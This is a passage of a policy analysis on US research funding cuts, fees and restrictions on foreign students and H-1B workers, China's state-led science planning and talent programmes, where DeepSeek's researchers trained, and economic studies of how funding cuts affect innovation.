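The main objection is that AI draws on the fields that would lose most. Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, pointed out that the AI Action Plan relies on NSF for much of its research while the administration guts the agency. Psychology has also contributed to AI. The psychologist David Rumelhart led the work that popularised backpropagation, the method developers use to train neural networks, and reinforcement learning took ideas from studies of how animals learn. NSF would now close its social and behavioural directorate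 and move only the grants that fit the administration's priorities, including some in cognitive science, to other parts of the agency.

Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, answered at the hearing that a golden age "is not measured by how much government spends" and that the money should go to the right priorities. The more substantial reply is that AI makes other sciences cheaper. Researchers can keep using the Protein Data Bank whatever happens to biology's budget, and AI may help them learn more from each new experiment. NSF also plans to fund very large datasets suited to AI across scientific fields. That partly answers the objection, because AlphaFold needed such a collection.

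Somebody still has to do the experiments that fill the datasets. The White House acknowledges in the AI Action Plan that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run experiments on a larger scale. A 72% cut to biology makes that harder, unless automated laboratories become much cheaper very quickly. The mission's commitments might pay for some of the lost work, but they go to problems that officials have chosen, and when the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, nobody was collecting protein shapes for AI.

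By the logic of Kealey's model, AI passed critical mass long ago, and companies will go on funding it whatever NSF does. Few companies do research in ecology or pure mathematics. A government that paid only for what companies neglect would therefore cut AI first, the opposite of what the budget request proposes. According to Seo's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy came close to this position when he told Congress that public money is best spent on foundational research. NSF defends its AI spending in similar terms, as a way to keep the field from following only "near-term market forces", and lists work on interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs) and on designs beyond deep learning. The same reasoning would protect mathematics and engineering, where the proposed cuts are more than twice as deep.

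## The case for restricting foreign students and their work permits

People who want fewer foreign students, or fewer of them working after graduation, make two arguments, one about jobs and one about China. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute and the Harvard economist George Borjas argue that student work permits and H-1B visas supply employers with cheaper workers. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that students carry American knowledge to China, a rival.

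### Cheaper workers and weak oversight

OPT has no annual cap, and in its first 12 months it has no wage floor of its own. For the 24-month extension, employers must promise to pay what similar American workers earn, but no official approves the salary in advance. Employers can also save money because they and their OPT workers can be exempt from federal payroll tax. A letter to DHS from Senator Schmitt's office (2025) cited an estimate that employers save about 8% on each OPT worker this way. The employer's exact share of the tax is 7.65%, or $6,885 a year on a salary of $90,000. The exemption normally ends once a student has spent five calendar years in the country, so it covers most master's graduates but few people who came for a doctorate. It therefore has little effect on the hiring of AI researchers.

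These workers also have less bargaining power. The Washington Examiner's *OPT out* (2026), an opinion piece for ending the programme, stresses that graduates must keep a job to keep their right to stay. They may be unemployed for at most 90 days during the first year of OPT.

Daniel Costa and Ron Hira of the Economic Policy Institute showed in 2020 that the wage floor for H-1B visas is low. About 60% of the jobs that the government certified for H-1B workers in 2019 were at the two lowest wage levels, both below the local median for the occupation. Employers can pay more than the floor, so this figure is a better measure of what the rules allow than of what workers earn. The institute wanted to keep the visas but raise the floor.

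Borjas argues that, over the longer run, immigration also discourages Americans from pursuing doctorates. In a 2005 paper, he estimated that when immigration raises the number of doctorates in a field by 10%, the pay of competing workers falls by 3% to 4%, though other economists find smaller effects or none. Lower pay deters Americans who could go into law or finance instead. It deters foreign students less, because the degree also gives them access to the American job market. Departments then recruit more abroad, so nobody has to make the career more attractive.

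DHS bases its case more on fraud. In May 2026 the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) called OPT a "magnet for fraud", according to ICEF Monitor's *US immigration officials allege OPT is being widely abused* (2026). Investigators had found more than 10,000 participants at "highly suspect employers", some of which listed home addresses as the workplace of hundreds of students. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* also mentions "pay-to-stay" schemes, in which people in effect buy a visa. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the department's remedy, accepts that the misconduct is serious. The suspect cases make up about 3% of OPT participants, and DHS has not established that all of them are fraudulent.

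Jacobs (2026) argues in *DHS's Crackdown on OPT Fraud Will Not Fix the Program's Biggest Problems* that enforcement against fraud is not enough. The paper was written for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration. DHS seems to agree with Jacobs, since it has proposed to shrink the whole programme.

### Where the rules stand

By early December 2026 the administration had tried several restrictions, and most were either proposals or in the courts.

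| Measure | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OPT fee | $70,000 for initial OPT, $30,000 for each later period | Proposed in October 2026; comments closed on 9 November |
| H-1B fee of 2025 | $100,000, mainly for workers hired from abroad | Renewed for a year in September 2026, but two judges have blocked it |
| New H-1B fee | $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap | Proposed in August 2026, for petitions filed in 2027 |
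| Limit on student stays | Fixed period of up to four years | A judge struck it down in November 2026 before it took effect |
| H-1B lottery weighted by wage | One to four entries per applicant | In force since early 2026 |
| Ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers | Applies to people with ties to China's military research | In force since 2020 |

### What the OPT fee would cost

The school would pay the OPT fee before recommending a student. DHS says that schools could pass the cost on to students or employers, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools' First OPT Recommendations* (2026). Shen points out that the money would go to the Treasury's general fund, not to fraud investigators. Fees for a science or engineering graduate's three years would total $100,000, or $130,000 if the student had already used OPT for an internship.

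If the graduate has a master's degree and starts on $90,000, roughly a normal salary in computing, the $100,000 fee equals 37% of gross pay over three years without raises. The employer would owe $70,000 of it at the start, which is 78% of the first year's salary. The employer saves $20,655 in payroll tax over the three years, so the fee is almost five times the advantage that Schmitt complains about. For an AI company that pays a new researcher $300,000 a year, the fee is 11% of three years' pay, and the company would probably pay it. The fee would burden start-ups and ordinary engineering firms much more than the companies that build frontier models.

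The best defence of the fee is that it sorts people by the value of their work. DHS wants schools to recommend "only the most promising students", and an employer's willingness to pay is one sign of promise. But willingness to pay is a poor measure for graduates who join a university laboratory or start a company, since they may do valuable work for little pay.

DHS said it set the STEM OPT fee to match the H-1B fee so that employers could not use OPT to avoid it, according to *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration. The fees match only loosely, because an H-1B worker can usually stay six years and the proposed H-1B fee would not apply to extensions. The H-1B fee therefore comes to about $17,200 per year of work, compared with $33,300 for the OPT fee.

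The department also played down how many students the fee would affect, noting that only about 20% of F-1 students used OPT in 2024. The 20% is a share of all F-1 students, including those who were years from graduating. According to the Institute for Progress, 54% of F-1 graduates use OPT, as do 67% of those with doctorates.

A $70,000 fee would probably put most sham employers out of business, because their customers are paying for a visa and not earning a real salary. But if 3% of participants are at suspect employers, the fee would also fall on about 32 other students for each of them. The Institute for Progress would bar suspect employers instead. Supporters of the fee can reply that one investigation probably missed some cases.

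The proposal also has a legal weakness. Immigration law lets DHS charge what its services cost, and Shen argues that a fee meant to shrink a programme is a tax. DHS relies on its power to set the conditions on which foreigners enter, the power under which a federal appeals court upheld OPT in 2022. Judges have already considered a similar question about H-1B visas.

### The H-1B fee in court

President Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee by proclamation in September 2025. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for the 20 states that had sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend his order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still extended the fee for a year (Reuters, *Trump extends push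 for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). Less than two weeks later a second judge, Haywood Gilliam in California, blocked it (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026) on the ground that the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

The White House expects to win on appeal. Its spokesperson noted that a judge in Washington had upheld a nearly identical order, according to California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee*.

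Supporters of the $100,000 H-1B fee can point to a drop in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, the employers that critics of H-1B complain about most. Those registrations reportedly fell 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). The fee doesn't explain the whole drop, because the government began weighting the lottery by wage in the same season, which also hurt firms that pay at the lower wage levels. The fee also affected other employers. First-time petitions for workers abroad fell by more than 90% after the proclamation, according to Shen.

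The August 2026 proposal would change the fee's legal basis from restricting entry to recovering the cost of running the immigration system, including immigration courts and visa processing abroad. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) divides costs of $8.78 billion by 85,000 visas to get $103,265 per visa. Employers of new H-1B workers would together pay more than the immigration service's entire 2025 funding of $7.4 billion. DHS considered spreading the cost across all applicants but thought many of them were less able to pay.

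The estimate assumes that employers would still use all 85,000 visas. They submitted 211,600 registrations in the last lottery, so demand could fall by about 60% before any visa went unused. It is hard to know whether demand would fall further at that price.

The new fee matters more for foreign students than the 2025 fee, which mostly did not apply to graduates who changed status inside the country. The new one would apply to them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). A graduate who used three years of OPT and then moved to an H-1B at a private company would therefore cost $203,265 in total. Universities and non-profit research organisations would remain exempt from the H-1B fee, according to Ogletree (2026), a law firm. A university could petition directly for its own graduate and avoid both charges, so the rules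 would burden companies more than academic laboratories.

### A fixed limit on student stays

The rule of July 2026 would have replaced the open-ended "duration of status", under which schools report on their foreign students through a federal database, with a fixed period of no more than four years. DHS argued that fixed dates would give its officers regular occasions to check for fraud and security risks, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). When it proposed the change, it cited more than 13,000 students since 2020 who had switched schools before classes began or during their first term. Over 4,400 of them had left higher education for English-language courses, according to *Proposed Changes to F-1, J-1, (students) and I Nonimmigrant Classifications*, a legal summary. Some students probably use a well-known university's admission letter to get a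 visa they could not otherwise get. But the United States hosts more than a million foreign students in a typical year, so the early switchers are well under 1%.

The limit would have affected doctoral students most, since they usually take five or six years and would each have needed an extension. Many graduates starting OPT would have needed one as well as a work permit, which could have delayed their start dates, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). Nixon Peabody (2026), another law firm, notes that students would have had 30 days to leave after finishing, down from 60.

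Universities and unions sued. Judge F. Dennis Saylor postponed the rule in September and struck it down in November, ruling that it was "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the department's authority (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

### Knowledge carried to a rival

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian research serves the armed forces. The ban, which President Biden kept, exempts undergraduates and depends mainly on where an applicant has studied or worked. The Georgetown centre CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

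The concern behind the ban has a factual basis. In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China's military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, some of whom hid their employer. In 2024 the House committee found nearly 9,000 papers that researchers with Pentagon or intelligence funding had written with Chinese co-authors. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing" in 2025.

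Published papers are weak evidence of a leak, because anyone in Beijing can read them. But if Kealey is right that only active researchers can use published science, the training in a doctorate transfers far more than a paper does, and the committee should worry more about students than co-authors.

Some espionage cases involving foreign students and researchers are well documented. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering, worked for China's Ministry of State Security, and received an eight-year prison sentence in 2023. American prosecutors charged Yanqing Ye, a researcher at Boston University, with hiding her rank as a lieutenant in the Chinese army, but she had already returned to China. In the case closest to AI, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.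 Preventing thefts like Ding's depends on a company's own security, and limits on student visas would do little to help. Proven cases of spying by students are rare compared with the roughly 250,000 Chinese students in the United States in a typical recent year.

### The record of the China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the nearest thing to a test of how common such cases are. The department never published a full list of its prosecutions, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in December 2021. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction figure understates the initiative's record, since many defendants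 were in China, beyond the reach of US authorities.

A growing share of the China Initiative's cases involved professors who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. These cases went badly for prosecutors, who dropped charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, and lost their case against Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, whom a judge acquitted. But they did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese income, and he has since moved to a university in Shenzhen. When the Justice Department ended the initiative, the official in charge found no bias in the prosecutions but accepted that grouping them by country had created a harmful perception. The initiative turned up very little about students because it mostly pursued companies, hackers and faculty.

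The China Initiative also frightened scientists who had done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. The same study found that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left in 2021, up from 900 in 2010, though the number was already rising before the initiative began.

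Studies of publications show smaller effects. Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that US-China tensions had cut the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Chinese researchers also cited American science less, but their average productivity did not fall, so there is little sign that the restrictions slowed Chinese science, if that was their aim. The average could still hide losses in a few military fields, the ones the House committee cares about.

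### What those who favour limits reply

Defenders of the security case argue that convictions are the wrong measure, because a student can take home everything learned in an American laboratory without breaking the law. China's 2017 intelligence law also obliges citizens to help its security services, and the Chinese government's main scholarship programme requires recipients to return. On this view, the United States should act before it issues a visa, as the 2020 ban does. But the ban judges people by their former university, so it stops many harmless students and misses dangerous ones with ordinary backgrounds.

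This reply is hard to reconcile with the fee on OPT. If the danger is that trained people take their knowledge to China, charging $100,000 to let them stay and work in California increases that danger. Someone who took the security argument seriously would screen Chinese applicants hard at entry and then try to keep the ones who got in. The administration has been inconsistent about Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of those in critical fields, and three months later the president said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

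The labour case is easier to make because it does not require showing that any student is dangerous or dishonest. Its advocates can drop the fraud argument and still hold that a programme Congress never wrote into law, with no cap and a tax break, gives employers a reason to prefer foreign graduates. Ending the payroll-tax exemption and setting a wage floor would answer most of that complaint, at far less cost to AI companies and universities than a six-figure fee. These changes would not satisfy people who think the job market has too many foreign graduates, whatever they earn.

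## China's state-led approach, and other countries recruiting researchers

China's leaders want one national plan to cover research grants, student visas and power lines. In the United States, different bodies decide on these and often work against each other. China's leaders argue, as the American coalition does, that each input raises the value of the others. They also argue that training a researcher takes about ten years from the start of university, so somebody has to create university places long before companies know whom they will need. A government can do that, and can also build the laboratories and computing centres where the graduates will work. The danger is that a planner's wrong guess affects the whole country, while a company's mostly hurts the company.

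### University places and research money

China began expanding its universities rapidly in 1999. Colleges and universities admitted about 1.1 million undergraduates in 1998 and 10.7 million in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. Graduate schools had 4.3 million students in 2025, and 1.17 million graduated.

The government concentrated its research money on a small number of these institutions. Project 211, which began in 1995, supported about 100 universities. Project 985 followed in 1998 and eventually chose 39. Peking and Tsinghua universities each received 1.8 billion yuan in its first three years. In 2017 the "Double First-Class" scheme replaced both projects. It now covers 147 universities, about one in twenty, and officials judge individual departments as well as whole universities. In 2022 they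 publicly warned 15 universities about weak departments.

China now awards more doctorates in science and engineering than any other country. Its universities awarded 53,000 in 2022, compared with 45,000 in the United States in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Relative to population, the United States still awards more than three times as many. But students on temporary visas earn 38% of the American degrees, so American citizens and permanent residents earn about 28,000 a year, roughly half the Chinese number.

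China's spending on research and development rose from 2.44 trillion yuan in 2020 to 3.93 trillion in 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). After adjusting for lower prices in China, the National Science Board estimates that China overtook the United States in 2024, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion. At market exchange rates, China's 2025 total was about $569 billion, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The adjusted figure is a better guide to how many scientists China can employ, while the unadjusted one is a better guide to how many imported chips and instruments it can buy, since these cost Chinese laboratories at least as much as American ones.

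### Bringing researchers home

China has run programmes to attract researchers from abroad since the 1990s. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists high pay, housing and research money. After American prosecutors began to investigate its members in 2018, Chinese officials stopped mentioning it in public. Reuters reported in 2023 that a less publicised programme called Qiming had replaced it and offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

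In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the plan's branch for younger scientists. Those who returned were good researchers but, as a group, not among the very best of their generation abroad. They then published more than comparable scientists who stayed overseas, mainly as senior authors and in fields that need expensive equipment. Shi and his colleagues attribute this to bigger budgets and larger teams. Money therefore seems to have increased the returners' output more reliably than it attracted the top people.

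On 1 October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreigners with science or engineering degrees. Unlike the American H-1B, it doesn't require sponsorship by an employer. China had published the rule in August, before President Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee in September, though the timing of the launch made it look like a response. Many Chinese internet users objected to the visa because almost one in five young people looking for work in the cities could not find any. The rule didn't make clear whether visa holders could take an ordinary job without a separate work permit. China also starts with few foreign residents, only about 850,000 among 1.4 billion people in the 2020 census.

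### The plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature approved the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, sets a target for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation. Meeting the target would raise spending by at least 40% by 2030, although the target rate is lower than the 9.1% growth China achieved in 2025. The target is "anticipatory", meaning a forecast that officials try to meet, whereas the targets for grain capacity and carbon emissions are binding.

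The planners also want basic research to take a significantly larger share of total R&D spending, but give no figure. The share passed 7% for the first time in 2025, compared with about 15% in the United States.

One chapter covers education, science and the supply of skilled people together. Officials plan to add universities to the Double First-Class list, found new research universities and open courses in AI and chip design. Institutions that take on national research projects will get more student places. Tying places to projects is the clearest example of joint planning, because one decision provides both the money for a project and the people to work on it. The government also promises an immigration system for skilled foreigners.

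China's AI priorities include Chinese-made chips, cheaper ways to train models and a national network for sharing computing power. Officials will study whether to build very large computing clusters and want to place computing facilities near clean electricity, which China is adding much faster than the United States. They mention "general AI" as a goal but devote far more space to "AI+", a campaign to get AI into factories, farms, hospitals and government offices.

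Some of the research reforms Beijing is proposing resemble those Kratsios wants in Washington, including prizes, simpler grants and money for projects on which reviewers disagree. The main difference is that Beijing is proposing them while its budget grows.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The release cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day. To learn where DeepSeek's researchers came from, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up everyone named on the company's five main papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scientific publications. OpenAlex records the institution an author gives on each paper, which let them reconstruct careers year by year. In June 2026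 they repeated the analysis for the Hoover Institution with two more papers and a stricter rule for including people.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |

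In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and returned, and 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. Only seven had moved from China to the United States and stayed. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. Most of the 13 people with long American careers also returned. The length of their stay did not predict whether they returned, but 13 people are too few to establish that.

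Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has trouble retaining the people it trains and, as a separate problem, that China now produces leading AI researchers who never go to the United States. The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger.

The sample can't show how many Chinese graduates of American universities go home. Everyone in it worked on a Chinese company's papers, so people who returned to China are bound to dominate. A similar study of OpenAI's authors would find many Chinese-born researchers who had stayed. The sample also reflects the hiring policy of the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told interviewers in 2024 that he preferred young graduates of Chinese universities.

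Publication records for Chinese researchers are unreliable because many researchers share the same name in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the OpenAlex catalogue against the publications of 900 Chinese scholars. They found that it often combined different people into one record, including what were probably three researchers called Zhiguo Zhang. OpenAlex's staff accept in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that a researcher can be linked to an organisation they have no connection to.

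Several entries in the 2025 study look like errors of this kind. The American institutions on its list include Pfizer, a cancer centre and a children's hospital. The study lists Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. One of its most cited authors with a long American career is a Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University, where a well-known climate scientist has the same name.

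Mistakenly merging two people's records tends to add foreign affiliations that do not belong to the DeepSeek author. It also adds publications, which may partly explain why the authors with American ties seem the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations in the update. Correcting these mistakes would probably raise the share who trained only in China. Other errors make that share look too high, because a master's degree abroad often leaves no publication. The share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10% to 24% between the two rounds, and nobody knows where they trained.

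### Waste, duplication and limits on openness

Official documents support much of the criticism of China's approach. In the five-year plan, the leadership promises to tackle "vicious competition" between companies and admits that demand is weak and local governments are heavily in debt. Premier Li Qiang called the gap between supply and demand "acute", according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race*. Government revenue fell by 1.7% in 2025 while research spending rose by 8.1%. Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority* (2026) reports academics' concern that economic development is becoming "subservient" to technology.

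Local officials tend to promote the same industries because Beijing rewards them for it. The city of Wuhan backed HSMC, a chip company that was supposed to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed without making a chip. After 2022, local governments and companies announced hundreds of AI data centres, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. President Xi Jinping asked officials that year whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

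Government targets can also reward the wrong work. For years local governments paid for patents, and inventors filed huge numbers of minor ones. Beijing told local governments to end the payments by 2025, and that year the number of new utility models, which are cheap patents that officials barely examine, fell by 27%. Economists Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied subsidies to Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2018 and found little sign that the money went to more productive firms or raised the recipients' productivity.

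Chinese universities hire and promote young scientists partly on how many papers they publish and which official titles they hold, and this hurts basic research. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* summarises a New York Times report that found China still struggles to give young researchers enough freedom and patience. The mathematicians Hong Wang and Yu Deng, who won Fields Medals in 2026, began their studies in China but built their careers in the West.

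The state also limits contact with the outside world. It blocks many foreign websites and requires companies to make their chatbots follow its political rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

Some Americans think Chinese models rely more on copying than on research. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai used large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the accusations are true, part of China's AI capability depends on American companies staying ahead.

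Defenders of planning can reply that the results have been good despite the waste. Robert Atkinson runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy. In *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026), he said that the belief that China could not innovate had proved false. The university association AAU attributes China's rise to "deliberate, long-term national investment". Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China, where his company developed Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost.

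These successes support state funding of universities more than subsidies to chosen companies, which have a much weaker record. The state trained most of DeepSeek's staff, but it did not choose the company, which grew out of a private hedge fund. China's economy also grew enormously over the same decades, so research would have expanded under almost any policy, though the country would probably have spent less on science.

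### What other countries offer researchers

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, sees openness as America's lasting advantage over China and warns that broad restrictions push researchers to other countries. Other rich countries were already gaining foreign students before 2025. The National Science Board reports that between 2017 and 2023 foreign enrolment rose by 85% in Canada, 72% in Britain and 63% in Germany, while it fell by 3% in the United States.

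Since the American cuts began, several governments have offered money to researchers who might leave.

| Place | Money | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €500 million, 2025–27 | Longer grants and extra money for researchers who relocate |
| France | €100 million | A share of the cost when institutions recruit from abroad |
| Britain | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers, counting team members, at 12 institutions |
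| Canada | C$1.7 billion over 12 years | More than 1,000 researchers, plus laboratories |
| Japan | ¥100 billion (about $700 million) | Posts and research funding for scientists from abroad |

The European Union's offer is about €167 million a year, or roughly 2% of NSF's 2026 appropriation. Canada's offer is the most serious because it pays for research chairs and laboratories over a long period. It provides about C$1.7 million per researcher, compared with £675,000 to £900,000 in Britain.

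Early counts of researchers who moved are small. Aix-Marseille University in France set aside €15 million in March 2025 for scientists leaving the United States and received almost 300 applications. Its first eight recruits arrived that June. The Austrian Academy of Sciences announced 25 recruits from American institutions in July 2025. CNN counted at least 85 scientists who left American institutions for full-time posts in China between the start of 2024 and September 2025. Even if Britain and Canada fill every post, they will recruit about 1,100 people over several years, while American universities award 45,000 science and engineering doctorates a year. Established scientists bring students and projects with them, so the loss would be larger than the number of scientists who leave, but still a small part of American research.

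Many more researchers want to move than there are places for them. In 2025, the European Union's main fellowship for postdoctoral researchers received 17,058 applications for about 1,650 awards. Applications were up 65% from the year before. Most applicants lived outside the United States, so researchers leaving the United States compete mainly with people from other countries.

These offers will probably attract few people from leading AI companies, since no public university in Europe can match those companies' pay or computing power. They matter more to academics and to new doctoral graduates who have not yet chosen a country to work in.

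Some of the countries recruiting researchers have also become harder to enter. A five-year Global Talent visa for Britain costs a researcher about £5,900, including the health surcharge. The British government is also cutting the time that most foreign graduates can stay to look for work, from two years to 18 months. Canada planned to admit 155,000 new foreign students in 2026, about half its previous target.

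## Whether cuts to public research reduce innovation, and how soon

Economists cannot observe how the American economy would have fared without a given research cut, so they look for past changes in funding that had little to do with how promising the research was. They then compare people who lost funding with similar people who did not. Some of these studies follow individual scientists and others follow the whole economy, which partly explains why their estimates differ so much in size.

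### Researchers whose field lost money

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) uses records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. It links everyone the grants paid, including students, to their tax records, patents and publications.

Federal research money reaches universities through hundreds of narrow programmes, such as one for cardiovascular disease. The economists looked for programmes whose total funding fell by at least 40% in a single year, after two fairly steady years, and later recovered. They found 61, and compared the roughly 1,300 researchers who depended on them with 16,700 who depended on 210 programmes without such a fall. Short dips are useful because they usually result from the way agencies set budgets. An agency that increases one programme often has to cut another. A field in real decline would not get its money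 back two or three years later. As a check, the economists looked at private companies in the same industries and technologies, and found no change in the number of start-ups or patents.

The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers didn't. Their federal funding was 28% lower on average in the years after the cut.

| Outcome for one researcher in one year | Average | Effect of the funding cut |
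|---|---|---|
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | 0.23% | Down 0.18 points, about 80% of the average |
| Chance of inventing something that earns a patent | 0.23% | Up 0.26 points, roughly double |
| Number of publications | 0.30 | Down 15% |
| Number of publications in basic research | 0.085 | Down 26% |
| Chance of working at a university | 50% | Down about 30% of the average |

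Patents rose, but the extra patents were mostly narrow, and later inventors seldom cited them. Companies were also more likely to own them. Over 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to a firm that had paid for the inventor's research, since company contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights to the results. Federal grants normally leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them. The cuts therefore changed who controlled the research as well as how much of it there was.

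The figure for start-ups is the most striking and the least certain. Very few researchers join a new high-tech company in any year, so among 1,300 people the effect is about two fewer joining each year. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 13% to one of more than 100%, which is impossible. The publication figure comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so it misses nearly all of computer science. The overall fall in publications is also not statistically significant once the economists allow for researchers in the same programme having similar outcomes, although the falls in basic and highly cited papers remain significant. After 27 sudden increases in funding, researchers published more and patented less, as one would expect, but the paper's account of the effect on start-ups is inconsistent.

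The sample leaves out Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which have trained many of the leading people in AI. Their professors can probably find company money more easily than professors at Iowa or Cincinnati, which are in the sample.

### Applicants who narrowly won or lost a grant

Other economists compare applicants whose proposals fell just above and just below an agency's funding cutoff. These proposals are about equally good, so later differences between the applicants probably come from the money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this method to proposals that NIH reviewed between 1980 and 2000. They found that winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

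Jacob and Lefgren's comparison of applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost is some of the best evidence that cuts do little harm. They thought the effect was small because many of the losers found money elsewhere. That is harder when a whole field loses funding than when one applicant does, because everyone in the field then applies to the same few alternative funders. The comparison therefore probably understates the effect of a general cut.

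Rejection also drives some people out of research. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found in 2019 that young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to leave the NIH system permanently than those who narrowly won one. Those who stayed later wrote more influential papers than the narrow winners, perhaps because less determined applicants had left.

A delay in funding can have a similar effect to a cut. Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues studied laboratories that relied on a single NIH grant. When the renewal came more than 30 days late, staff were 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. About half of those who stopped working there seem to have left the country permanently.

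Public grants also help companies that never receive them. Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues used quirks in the NIH's reviewing rules that gave some research areas more money than others for no scientific reason. Each extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied Department of Energy grants to small firms and estimated that for every patent by a recipient, other inventors produced three more. About 60% of that spillover stayed in the United States. This is one of the few measurements of how much of the benefit from public grants stays in the country that pays for them.

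### Research budgets and national productivity

Studies of individual grants miss benefits that turn up years later in unrelated industries. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to capture these benefits by looking at the whole American economy. They collected research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for the five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending.

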